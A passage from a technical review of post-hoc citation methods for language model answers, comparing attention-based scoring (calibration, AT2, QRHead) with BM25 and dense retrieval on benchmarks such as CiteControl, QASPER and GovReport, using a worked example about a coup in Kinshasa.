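Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026), in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, measured how much position bias calibration removes. They scored the same documents in their default order and in four shuffled orders, then compared the scores using Kendall's $\tau$, a correlation that is 1 if the rankings are identical. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of scientific claims, $\tau$ was 0.25 without calibration and 0.43 with it. Calibration also improved the rankings, but they still depended heavily on the order of the documents.

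Calibration can also remove the signal itself. In another test, each question came with a long description of the person asking and what they needed. Llama-3.1-8B's ranking score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 without calibration and 0.23 with it. The run with "N/A" still contained the description, which was enough to direct attention to the relevant documents, so the subtraction took away part of what made them stand out. When Karypis and colleagues left the description out of the calibration run, the score rose to 0.81. They also propose a mixture of the two baselines:

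$$S_\lambda(s) = A(q, I) - \big[\lambda\, A(\varnothing, I) + (1 - \lambda)\, A(\varnothing, \varnothing)\big]$$

$A$ is the attention to document $s$, $q$ is the question, $I$ is the added instructions, and $\varnothing$ marks any input left out of the run. Standard calibration uses $\lambda = 1$. The paper recommends $\lambda = 0$ if each question has its own instructions and there is no data for tuning.

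Buchmann and Gurevych dropped calibration because it made citations worse in preliminary experiments. Karypis and colleagues' result suggests a possible reason. When passages are scored by attention from the answer, the question has the role that the instructions had in that result. If the calibration run replaces only the answer with "N/A", the question can still direct attention to [2] and [4], and subtracting the calibration scores removes that attention from the final scores. A baseline without the question might work better, but a builder would have to test it on questions with known evidence.

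### Recovering weights that fast code does not store

The model computes attention weights during generation, but most systems don't keep them. A full table of weights for a 4,000-token text has 16 million entries per head, or about 16 billion for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, saves memory and time by working through the text in blocks and never storing the whole table.

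A citation method needs only the rows for the answer's tokens, which for a ten-token answer means about 41 million entries instead of 16 billion. To get them, Buchmann and Gurevych run the model once more over the prompt and the finished answer, and they describe this as the fastest available method. Cohen-Wang and colleagues save the model's internal states during generation and recompute only the weights they need. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, AT2, including this recomputation, took less than half the time of a single run of the model. A method that uses a single head needs even fewer weights, since it can ignore the other 1,023 heads.

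A builder could score passages for a closed model's answer by feeding the text to an open model and reading the attention there. The highest-scoring passages might well support the answer, but the scores would not be evidence of which passages the closed model used.

### Does attention explain an answer?

In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output, mostly using small text classifiers with a single layer of attention. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. They could often change the weights substantially with little effect on the output. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested how setting individual weights to zero affected the output. According to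 Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who summarize both studies, the size of a weight helped predict this effect, but gradients predicted it better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that finding different attention weights that produce the same output doesn't discredit the original weights, because an output can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each input, while a real model must compute its weights with the same parameters for all inputs.

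The way a head works explains part of the disagreement. A head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the token and adds up the results:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The citation score includes only the weights $a_{ij}$, not the vectors $v_j$ or anything later layers do with the weighted sum. A token with a lower weight can therefore contribute more to the sum. A weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.03, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. If passages [4] and [5] contain the same sentence, their vectors may be nearly equal, so shifting attention from one to the other changes the output very little. In that case, Jain and Wallace's finding is what we would expect from a model that relies on both.

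AT2 uses all the attention heads together to predict the effects of removing text, which leaves open whether a single weight explains anything. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 400 examples from each of four datasets of news summaries and questions, and scored the methods by the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 consistently beat both gradients and the plain average over all heads, and did about as well as fitting a new ContextCite-style model for each answer with many removals. For Phi-3.5-mini, the plain average predicted poorly, but AT2 was reliable. The 2019 doubts therefore apply well to averaged attention, but not to attention in general.

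Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, found a similar gap for models that reason about images, where the "passages" are regions of a picture. They also trained on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the averages over five kinds of task were:

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Top-5 drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 |
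| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Learned head weights | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Random scores probably do better than zero on the first measure because they are all positive, so their sum is larger when more of the picture remains. Average attention does only slightly better than random scores. Like AT2, the method uses a plain weighted sum of heads, and Kang and colleagues found that deeper networks were no more accurate.

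Both studies train and test on the same kind of removal, so their methods have the same advantage as ContextCite on the linear datamodeling score. Some of the evidence is more independent. AT2 worked about as well when trained on a general instruction dataset as when trained on examples from the task itself. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked HotpotQA questions again with only the passages that AT2 ranked highest, the model's answers improved, and by more than when the passages were chosen using averaged attention or 32 removals per answer. This shows that the passages were useful for answering, but not that the model had used them the first time.

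Attention scores can stay high in the two cases where removal tests are misleading. If [4] and [5] report the same coup, leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, but head A might put 0.30 of its weight on one and 0.25 on the other, and both would still rank high. If the model can give the date without any source, removing [4] changes little, but the head may still attend to [4]. That attention score is correct only if the model took the date from [4], and the attention weights can't show whether it did. Changing the date in [4] would be a better test. If attention shows use, the altered passages that receive the most attention should be the ones whose false facts appear in the answers.

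Even a passage that contradicts the answer can receive high attention. The heads help compute the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and the decoding rule then picks one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog" and probably attends to text relevant to both. If passage [3] gave a different date for the coup and the model nearly chose that date, [3] could score almost as high as [4]. A builder should therefore check that a highly ranked passage supports the answer before citing it.

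### Information that reaches the answer indirectly

The score counts only direct attention from the answer to a passage. But the tokens of [4] may already carry the fact from [2] that Kinshasa is the capital. If the answer receives this fact through [4], then passage [2] scores close to zero even though the answer depended on it.

The order of the passages affects this route, because a token can draw only on text that comes before it. If [4] came before [2] in the prompt, its tokens couldn't contain anything from [2], and the model would have to combine the two facts later, for example in the question, which usually follows the passages. Van Dort and Heuss found that a signal from a country's name in the document reached the citation through the same name in the question. Attention from the answer to the question isn't credited to any passage, so the score leaves out information that reaches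 the answer through the question.

Learned weights can't fully correct for this. Hiding [2] during AT2's training hides it from every later token, including those in [4], so the measured effect includes the indirect route. But the features used to predict this effect contain only direct attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their features leave out interactions between input tokens.

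Other methods follow attention through several layers. If the answer puts 0.55 of its attention on [4] and the relevant tokens of [4] put 0.40 of theirs on [2], multiplying the two gives [2] an indirect share of 0.22. Kang and colleagues note that these methods reflect the model's behavior better than raw attention but become too slow for outputs of thousands of tokens. The methods also need the attention between passages, which a citation method otherwise doesn't have to recompute.

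### Masking the model's reasoning

Models that reason before they answer add another intermediate text. A model might first write "Passage 2 says the capital is Kinshasa, and passage 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004", and then give the date as its answer. It can copy the date from this reasoning, with little need to attend to passage 4 again. Buchmann and Gurevych found that attention-based citation works worse for Qwen3 models when the answer can attend to the reasoning. They therefore mask the reasoning tokens when they compute the attention, so that the answer can attend only to the prompt and to itself.

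This improves the citations, but the scores no longer describe the computation that produced the answer. The model originally wrote "28 March 2004" with its reasoning in context, while the masked run shows which passages it draws on when it processes the same answer without that reasoning. A reader who wants to verify the date only needs the cited passages to support it. But the scores can mislead a builder who wants to know where the date came from, because the model may have misread a passage or recalled the date from memory while reasoning, and the masked run could still point to [4].

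A builder could stay closer to the original computation by scoring in two stages, first finding the reasoning sentences behind an answer and then scoring the passages by the attention from those sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested AT2 on a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with the sentences of its reasoning among the possible sources. AT2 again beat averaged attention at predicting which sources the answer depended on. In the coup example, two-stage scoring might also make implicit evidence easier to find, because the reasoning mentions the capital and the answer doesn't. However, a mistake in the first stage would carry over to the second, and one reasoning sentence may itself depend on an earlier one.

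## Scoring passages by lexical and dense retrieval

Retrieval-based citation treats the answer as a search query and ranks the passages by how well they match it. Because it doesn't use the model's internal computations, it also works for closed models and stored answers. Schreieder and colleagues call the general approach post-generation attribution and found it in 18% of the work in which a model draws on outside sources. Some of these systems search a whole collection after the model has answered, which takes much more computation than ranking only the 20 or so passages already in the prompt.

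### Counting shared words with BM25

BM25 is a lexical method, which means that it compares words. It adds up a weight for every query word that a passage contains, and rare words have larger weights:

$$\text{BM25}(x, s) = \sum_{w \in x} \text{idf}(w)\, \frac{f(w, s)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(w, s) + k_1\big(1 - b + b\,|s| / \bar{\ell}\,\big)}$$

Here $x$ is the query, $f(w, s)$ is how often the word $w$ occurs in passage $s$, $|s|$ is the passage's length in words, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average passage length. Buchmann and Gurevych use the common settings $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) uses the same settings in its BM25 tests, but also drops words such as "the" and reduces the others to their stems.

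The constant $k_1$ limits the effect of repetition. In a passage of average length, a word that occurs once adds its weight to the score, a word that occurs twice adds 1.43 times its weight, and a word that occurs many times adds at most 2.5 times its weight. The constant $b$ corrects for passage length. In a passage twice the average length, a word that occurs once adds 0.69 times its weight.

One common formula for the weight is $\text{idf}(w) = \ln\frac{N + 1}{n_w + 0.5}$, where $N$ is the number of passages in a reference collection and $n_w$ is the number of those passages that contain the word $w$. Buchmann and Gurevych take these counts from the training sets of their benchmark.

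For the coup question, let the query be "When was the coup in the capital of the DR Congo? 28 March 2004". Passage [2] names Kinshasa as the capital of the DR Congo, and [4] reports a coup in Kinshasa on that date. Let the first distractor, [1], be about Brazzaville, the capital of the Republic of the Congo, and the second, [3], about a festival in Kinshasa in March 2004. All four have average length and contain each matching word once. With invented counts from 10,000 reference passages, the weights are:

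| Word | Reference passages with the word | Weight | Passages in the prompt with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 300 | 3.5 | [4] |
| March | 500 | 3.0 | [3], [4] |
| 2004 | 400 | 3.2 | [3], [4] |
| coup | 50 | 5.3 | [4] |
| capital | 400 | 3.2 | [1], [2] |
| DR | 100 | 4.6 | [2] |
| Congo | 50 | 5.3 | [1], [2] |

Adding up the weights gives these scores:

| Passage | Answer alone as query | Question and answer as query |
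|---|---|---|
| [1] Brazzaville | 0 | 8.5 |
| [2] Kinshasa is the capital | 0 | 13.1 |
| [3] Festival | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| [4] Coup | 9.7 | 15.0 |

When the query is the answer alone, a system that cites two passages would cite the ones about the coup and the festival. Passage [2] scores zero because it contains no part of the date. Adding the question to the query moves [2] into second place, but only because the question happens to use the words "capital", "DR" and "Congo". The word "Kinshasa" connects the two required passages, but BM25 can't use it because it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

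This problem becomes serious with a longer chain. If the question asked about the capital of the country that Patrice Lumumba led, a third passage would have to identify that country as the DR Congo. BM25 would find the third passage easily through the rare name "Lumumba". But [2], now in the middle of the chain, would share only "capital" with the query and score 3.2, less than the festival passage.

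### Comparing vectors instead of words

BM25 can't match "capital" with "seat of government". Dense retrieval can, because training teaches its encoder to give texts on the same matter similar vectors. The score is either the dot product of the two vectors or their cosine similarity, which *DeepSciVerify* (2026) uses to find the passages of a scientific paper that bear on a claim:

$$\cos(x, s) = \frac{v_x \cdot v_s}{\lVert v_x \rVert\, \lVert v_s \rVert}$$

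The dot product is the numerator of the cosine, without the division by vector length, so longer vectors also score higher. For a query vector (1, 0), the passage vector (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine and a dot product of 0.8, while (1.2, 1.6) has a lower cosine, 0.6, but a higher dot product, 1.2. Because the two scores can rank passages differently, a builder should use the one the encoder was trained with.

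Dragon, the dense retriever that Buchmann and Gurevych use, was trained with the dot product. As Lin, Asai and colleagues (2023) describe in *How to Train Your DRAGON*, it has two encoders with separate parameters, one for queries and one for passages. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(v_x \cdot v_{s^+})}{\exp(v_x \cdot v_{s^+}) + \sum_j \exp(v_x \cdot v_{s_j^-})}$$

where $s^+$ is a passage that matches the query and the $s_j^-$ are passages that don't. Instead of human judgments, Lin and colleagues used the rankings of five existing retrievers. They drew matching passages from a retriever's top ten and difficult non-matching ones from ranks 46 to 50.

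Half of Dragon's 28 million training queries were generated questions, and the other half were sentences taken from passages. The sentences matter for citation because the query is then an answer, which is usually a statement. On a test set whose queries are arguments instead of questions, a version trained only on the sentences scored 51.5, compared with 45.5 for one trained only on the questions.

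BGE-M3, which Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) present in *M3-Embedding*, uses the same encoder for queries and passages. It scales every vector to length one, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. It covers more than 100 languages, so it can match an English answer with a French passage that shares none of its words. The same encoder also produces two other scores. One is lexical, like BM25, but uses learned word weights. The other keeps a vector for every token, $e_i$ for the $N$ query tokens and $h_j$ for the passage tokens, and looks for the best match for each query token:

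$$s_{\text{mul}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; e_i \cdot h_j$$

These scores can capture details that may be lost when a single vector summarizes a whole passage. For example, a report of a coup on 27 March may have nearly the same vector as [4], but only [4] contains the token "28".

### Whether to search with the question, the answer or both

Buchmann and Gurevych measured what share of the answer's and the question's words appears in each kind of passage in CiteControl, counting every word equally.

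| Dataset and passage | Answer's words: required passage | Answer's words: distractors | Question's words: required passage | Question's words: distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 100% | 18% | 75% | 31% |
| BoolQ-M | 3% | 2% | 72% | 27% |
| MuSiQue, hop 0 | 97% | 10% | 44% | 43% |
| MuSiQue, hop −1 | 12% | 10% | 46% | 43% |
| MuSiQue, hop −2 | 8% | 10% | 40% | 43% |
| MuSiQue, hop −3 | 7% | 10% | 36% | 43% |
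| NeoQA chains, hop 0 | 96% | 43% | 65% | 50% |
| NeoQA chains, hop −1 | 48% | 43% | 71% | 50% |
| NeoQA, time between events | 17% | 14% | 67% | 54% |

On RepliQA, the answer alone is enough to find the passage because it is a phrase from that passage. BoolQ-M answers are only "yes" or "no", so retrieval depends entirely on the question. The gap between the two NeoQA hops exists partly because Buchmann and Gurevych labeled the passage that shared more words with the answer as hop 0.

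MuSiQue is the hardest case, because neither the answer's words nor the question's words distinguish the earlier passages from the distractors. Yet BM25 and Dragon both found the passage at hop −3 more often than the one at hop −2. Buchmann and Gurevych attribute this to the question, although the question's word overlap is lowest at hop −3. The more likely explanation is that the question often names the person or place at the start of the chain. A single rare name hardly changes the share of matching words, but BM25 gives it a large weight.

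When the search query contains both the question and the answer, a passage can score highly by matching the question rather than the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych give this as the reason the two retrievers do less well than expected at hop 0, where the answer appears word for word. In a long answer, adding the question to every statement also makes the searches favour the same passages. A reasonable rule is to include the question when the answer is a short phrase and to leave it out when each sentence makes sense without it. Searching with the question alone would return the same passages whatever the model answered.

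### Splitting the answer into claims

An answer sentence may combine facts from several passages, so researchers tried splitting it and searching for each part separately. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Attributions in Long Document Comprehension via Coarse Grained Answer Decomposition* (Ramu, Goswami and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of query: the whole sentence, a fine split into single facts, and a coarse split in which GPT-4 saw the question and divided the sentence only at logical breaks. The table gives the share of top-ranked source sentences that were correct. The web answers came from search engines such as Bing Chat, QASPER contains questions about scientific papers, and GTR is a dense retriever.

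| Query | Web answers: BM25 | Web answers: GTR | QASPER: BM25 | QASPER: GTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Coarse split | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Fine split | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The fine split did badly, especially with BM25, which had few words left to match. In the coup example, the festival and the coup would both score 6.2 for the fragment "It happened in March 2004". The coarse split gained three points on the web answers, but Ramu and colleagues attribute this to its skipping sentences that need no citation. Recall did not improve with either retriever, so the experiment gives little reason to think that splitting helps a retriever find the right passage.

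Splitting the answer may help more when a statement needs several citations. *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension* (2024) found that retrieval was good at choosing a single source sentence, while a system that split the answer and selected evidence with an entailment model did better when it could choose more than one.

None of this helps with "28 March 2004", which is too short to split. The missing fact, that Kinshasa is the capital, has to come from reasoning about the question and the passages. *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models* (Balasubramaniam, Basu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument, describing citation as a reasoning problem that earlier work had treated as retrieval. In its example, a language model expands the answer "Yes, both were American" into "Scott Derrickson is an American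 director" and "Ed Wood is an American filmmaker", each of which has an obvious source.

They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write such claims and their citations in one pass. Compared with asking for citations directly, this raised F1 from 0.696 to 0.802 on MuSiQue and from 0.608 to 0.751 on HotpotQA, but lowered it slightly on QASPER, from 0.491 to 0.478. The method needs a language model to read all the passages again, so it loses the main advantage of retrieval, which is that it needs little computation. Retrieval is still useful as a first step for long documents. When Balasubramaniam and colleagues used BM25 to cut long inputs to 10,000 or 15,000 characters, individual citations improved for both models they tested. But GPT-4.1 mini's citations, taken together, supported the answers less well, perhaps because BM25 had removed some of the evidence.

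### How long a passage should be

Documents and paragraphs are the usual units of citation. Schreieder and colleagues found them in 43% and 40% of the papers they reviewed, compared with 12% for sentences, although sentence-level citation is growing faster. Short passages save the reader time, but they can lack the words a search needs to find them. If a document reads "Kinshasa lies on the Congo River. It is the capital", a search for the capital of the DR Congo may miss the second sentence because it names neither the city nor the country.

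Long passages cause a different problem for dense retrieval, because one vector has to represent everything in them. Lin and colleagues trained Dragon on passages of at most 128 tokens and allowed 512 in some of their tests. MuSiQue's passages average 82 words and fit the training length well, but NeoQA's average 283 words, well beyond it. BGE-M3 accepts up to 8,192 tokens, which avoids cutting text off, but one sentence about the capital can still have little effect on the vector for a long article.

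A builder can cite paragraphs but search by sentence, giving each paragraph the score of its highest-scoring sentence. This somewhat favors long paragraphs, which have more chances of a good match. It also works only if each sentence makes sense by itself, so adding the document's title to every sentence before scoring helps.

### Typical errors

The most common risk is that a passage scores highly because it is on the right topic, even though it doesn't support the statement. If [1] reported a coup attempt in Lubumbashi, another city in the DR Congo, it would match "coup", "DR" and "Congo" and score 15.2, more than either required passage. Ramu and colleagues give a real example with MonoT5, a ranking model that reads the query and a candidate sentence together. The answer recommended coating cast iron with an oil-based primer before painting. With the whole answer sentence as the query,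 MonoT5 chose a source sentence about wiping cast iron with a damp rag and another about applying oil-based paint, and missed both sentences about primer.

The same answer also included the claim that cast iron paint is available on Amazon, which the source did not mention. MonoT5 returned a sentence inviting readers to see a guide to painting cast iron, because a ranking always puts something first, even if nothing supports the statement. A minimum score could prevent such citations, but Ramu and colleagues note that a suitable threshold is hard to find and differs between datasets. BM25 scores also grow with the number of matching query words. Passage [4] scored 9.7 with one query and 15.0 with the other, though its support for the date was the same.

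Negation is a second source of error. "No coup took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004" contains every word that [4] matched, so BM25 would give it about the same score, and exactly the same if the system drops "no" as a common word. On yes-or-no questions, the answers "yes" and "no" would produce nearly identical rankings. A dense retriever can in principle represent the difference, and BGE-M3's training data include sentence pairs labeled for whether one follows from the other. But most retrieval training teaches models to find passages relevant to a query, and a denial of the coup is highly relevant to a question about it. An entailment model or a human reader has to check whether the passage agrees with the answer.

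Repeated passages can also keep needed evidence from being cited. If a fifth passage repeats [4], both score 15.0, and a system limited to two citations never cites [2]. Both citations are correct, but together they are incomplete. Real evidence often overlaps like this. In *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which concerns citations to scientific papers, annotators marked an average of 7.27 supporting sentences per claim, some of them redundant. One remedy is to remove the words that [4] matched and search again. Only "capital", "DR" and "Congo" then remain, so [2] scores 13.1 and the duplicate scores zero. This fails if the first choice was wrong, because choosing the report from Lubumbashi would remove "DR" and "Congo" and leave [2] with a score of 3.2.

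### Why the score can't register use

A retrieval score depends only on the question, the answer and the passage. If one model reads the date in [4], another recalls it from training, and both write "28 March 2004", BM25 gives [4] a score of 15.0 in both cases. Even a better encoder would score [4] the same in both cases, because its input would be the same. The benchmark results are consistent with this. Across answers from six models, Dragon's average filtered recall on CiteControl stayed between 85.0% and 86.2%, while the average for the models' own written citations ranged from 27.2% to 89.3%. Dragon's results varied only because the models gave different answers and got different questions right.

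Researchers sometimes treat similarity as a sign of use anyway. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) compares sentences in an AI search engine's answer with sentences in the web pages it cites, and takes a similarity of 0.9 or more to suggest that the answer directly reflects the page. But if two news sites carry the same agency report, both will reach 0.9 even if the engine relied on only one of them. A close match is better evidence when the matching text is long and unusually worded and the model can't have seen it in training. The conclusion then depends on what the builder knows about the training data and the other passages, as well as on the score.

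This limit doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to verify the answer, because [4] supports the date however the model arrived at it. Scoring passages independently of the model also lets a builder replace the model without reselecting attention heads or retraining citation markers. But the interface could mislead the reader if it presents the passages as the origin of the answer. The label "passages that may support this answer" would describe retrieval-based citations more accurately than "sources used".

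## The three methods compared on the same answers

A fair comparison of citation methods keeps the answer fixed and changes only how the passages are scored. Buchmann and Gurevych did this with three Llama and three Qwen3 models. Each model answered the CiteControl questions and wrote its own citation markers. The researchers then ranked the passages for the same answers in five other ways: attention with all heads weighted equally, attention with AT2's learned weights, attention from QRHead's selected heads, BM25 and Dragon.

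### Average recall on CiteControl

The table gives the filtered recall in percent, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Written markers | Equal-weight attention | AT2 | QRHead | BM25 | Dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2 | 68.6 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 72.9 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 87.3 | 73.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9 | 61.4 | 81.1 | 84.8 | 73.8 | 85.2 |
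| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8 | 58.9 | 79.9 | 66.6 | 72.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3 | 50.9 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 72.7 | 85.5 |

Dragon had the highest average for three models, written markers for two and QRHead for one. Scores for written markers varied most between models. Replacing the model's own citations with Dragon's would gain 58 points with Llama-3.2-1B but lose four with Qwen3-32B.

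These figures measure support. Dragon ranked first for half of the models without access to their computation, so a high score on CiteControl isn't evidence that a method finds the passages a model used.

Dragon's results also suggest how much filtered recall depends on which questions a model answered correctly. On MuSiQue, Dragon scored 70.4 over all questions with the reference answers as queries, and between 71.3 and 74.5 over the six sets of questions that the individual models got right. Those sets were therefore slightly easier, and a gap of a few points between two models may come from the difference in their questions.

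### Explicit and implicit evidence

The averages weight the four datasets equally, although RepliQA hardly separates the methods. Its answers are phrases copied from the evidence, and every method scored above 98% on it, except for the markers written by the two smallest models. The differences come from the other three datasets, shown here for two models.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: BoolQ-M | Llama-3.1-8B: MuSiQue | Llama-3.1-8B: NeoQA | Qwen3-32B: BoolQ-M | Qwen3-32B: MuSiQue | Qwen3-32B: NeoQA |
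|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written markers | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Equal-weight attention | 89.6 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 15.0 | 48.0 | 41.4 |
| AT2 | 99.9 | 72.7 | 57.6 | 79.6 | 67.2 | 51.5 |
| QRHead | 99.9 | 71.1 | 78.2 | 61.6 | 70.5 | 65.9 |
| BM25 | 70.2 | 49.6 | 75.6 | 69.5 | 50.5 | 71.8 |
| Dragon | 100 | 71.8 | 68.6 | 100 | 73.8 | 68.7 |

On BoolQ-M, where the answer is only "yes" or "no", equal-weight attention scored 15.0 with Qwen3-32B. The test allows two citations per BoolQ-M question, so choosing two of the 20 passages at random would score 10. Scores also fell as the models got larger, from 93.0 with the smallest Llama model to 36.1 with the largest, and from 46.1 to 15.0 across the Qwen3 models.

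The attention weights still contained useful information, since AT2 uses the same weights and scored 79.6 with Qwen3-32B. The failure therefore comes mainly from averaging all heads equally. Larger models generally have more heads, so the few useful ones may make up a smaller share of the average. But selecting heads doesn't always work. With Qwen3-8B on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ-M, AT2 scored 94.4 and QRHead only 44.1. Good results on other questions don't guarantee good results on yes-or-no questions, so a builder who expects them should test the chosen heads on them.

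The distractors in BoolQ-M are random and so easy to rule out, which makes Dragon's perfect score there less impressive. Without BoolQ-M, QRHead would overtake Dragon for Llama-3.3-70B, with an average of 81.3 compared with 80.3.

BM25's score of about 70 is harder to explain. Buchmann and Gurevych attribute it to the implicit evidence, but BM25's query also included the question, which shares far more words with the evidence than with the distractors. The invented names in BoolQ-M may be the cause. BM25's word weights came from training data, and some implementations give no weight to a word that never occurs there, even though a rare name is the best clue to the right passage.

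### Chains of facts

On MuSiQue, the best attention method and Dragon had similar scores for most models, but they were good at finding different passages. Attention worked best at hop 0, the passage that contains the answer, and its recall fell at earlier hops. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, Buchmann and Gurevych found that attention brought the largest improvement over written markers at hop 0, while Dragon was strongest at the earlier hops. In the coup example, attention would be more likely to find the report of the coup, [4], and Dragon would be more likely to find the passage about the capital, [2].

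Qwen3-8B's written markers had the highest average score of any method for that model, but on MuSiQue they scored 68.0, below QRHead (70.5), AT2 (73.2) and Dragon (74.5). Their lead over the attention methods in average score came from BoolQ-M and NeoQA.

On NeoQA, BM25 beat Dragon for all six models, by 2 to 8 points. A likely reason is that NeoQA's articles are much longer than the passages used to train Dragon. Both retrievers did better on two-fact chains than on questions about the time between two events, whereas most models' written markers did better on the time questions.

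QRHead beat AT2 on NeoQA by 14 to 21 points for three of the models, and the two methods were within four points of each other for the rest. NeoQA has no training set, so Buchmann and Gurevych could fit AT2 only on the 264 questions in its development set, whereas AT2 normally learns from 2,000 prompts. QRHead needs fewer examples, so this comparison may understate how well AT2 performs with more data.

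### Llama and Qwen3

Attention-based citation worked better overall for the Llama models than for the Qwen3 models. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that it is sensitive to a model's architecture or training. But the gap varied by dataset, which suggests a narrower explanation. It was largest on BoolQ-M, with scores of at least 95.4 for Llama and at most 69.1 for Qwen3. There was almost no gap on MuSiQue, where QRHead scored 63.8 to 71.1 for Llama and 65.4 to 70.5 for Qwen3.

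The two families also differ in that the Qwen3 models generate reasoning before they answer, and the researchers masked this reasoning when they computed the attention scores. If Qwen3 reaches "yes" during its reasoning, its heads may attend little to the passages when it writes the word in its answer. Running Qwen3 with reasoning turned off would show whether the family or the reasoning is responsible.

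### Unequal conditions

The retrievers had an advantage because their query contained both the question and the answer, while the attention scores came only from the answer's tokens. The advantage matters most for implicit evidence. The attention scores could also include the weights from the question's tokens, as they did in the original equal-weight method.

Attention and retrieval had another advantage over written markers because they always filled every citation place, and there was one more place than there were required passages. A model writing markers wasn't given this number and often stopped too early.

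The extra places alone add little recall. Suppose a question needs two of 20 passages and the model correctly cites one. Filling the two remaining places at random would find the other passage with probability 2/19, raising expected recall from 50% to about 55%. Llama-3.1-8B's written markers trailed QRHead by 17 points on MuSiQue, so QRHead's ranking must contain information about which passages are needed. But a model told to cite exactly three passages would choose them better than at random, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap that would close.

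The extra citation doesn't lower recall either. On RepliQA and BoolQ-M, each answer needs one passage, but the attention and retrieval methods cite two, so at least half of their citations are unnecessary.

Finally, the methods differed in preparation. The researchers fitted AT2 and selected QRHead's heads separately for each model and dataset. Dragon received no training on these datasets, equal-weight attention needs none, and the models writing markers were given three examples in the prompt. The results for AT2 and QRHead therefore apply to builders with labeled questions similar to the ones users will ask.

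### Longer answers and new documents

Buchmann and Gurevych used two further datasets to test whether the attention methods work without such preparation. QASPER contains questions about scientific articles, and GovReport requires summaries of US government reports. They reused head weights from MuSiQue for QASPER and from RepliQA for GovReport, pairings they had chosen in preliminary experiments. Each method could cite two paragraphs per statement. The table gives the percentage of statements that an automatic judge considered supported by the cited paragraphs.

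| Model | QASPER: written | QASPER: QRHead | QASPER: Dragon | GovReport: written | GovReport: QRHead | GovReport: Dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 48.4 | 40.8 | 7.1 | 45.5 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3 | 67.7 | 62.5 | 59.0 | 85.0 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 75.7 | 65.1 | 43.1 | 86.7 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.0 | 61.0 | 53.7 | 24.1 | 61.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 69.4 | 63.3 | 43.6 | 67.2 | 59.6 |
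| Qwen3-32B | 63.5 | 62.6 | 58.2 | 48.3 | 60.8 | 51.7 |

QRHead beat Dragon in all twelve comparisons, by 3 to 11 points, and beat written markers in eleven. The exception was Qwen3-32B on QASPER, where written markers led by about one point. The judges' errors could explain a single three-point gap, but random errors are unlikely to explain a lead over Dragon in all twelve comparisons.

Longer answers probably account for much of the change from CiteControl. A full sentence gives the heads many more tokens from which to attend to the evidence than a short answer like "28 March 2004". The question also matters less for retrieval, since the answer contains most of the useful words and a request for a summary adds almost none.

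The kind of answer also mattered within QASPER, where attention-based citation did worse on yes-or-no questions than on the others. Yes-or-no answers share about 1% of their words with the evidence, compared with 85% for answers copied from the article and 63% for answers in the model's own words.

Equal-weight attention came close to QRHead for Llama-3.1-8B, with 67.4 on QASPER and 83.8 on GovReport. For Qwen3-32B it scored only 39.9 and 31.2, lower than every other method. Long answers therefore don't make it competitive in every model.

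Unlike the CiteControl results, these figures include statements that no paragraph supports. Llama-3.2-1B stayed below 50% with every method, and some of its remaining statements may be wrong. Unsupported statements lower every method's score for a model but affect the order of the methods less, because all the methods score the same answers.

### Attention, matching and prompting on long documents

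*Reading Citations from Attention* compares its single-head method with written citations and dense retrieval on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of 1,000 questions and summarization tasks on long documents in English and Chinese. Each citation must point to particular sentences in a document that can contain hundreds of them.

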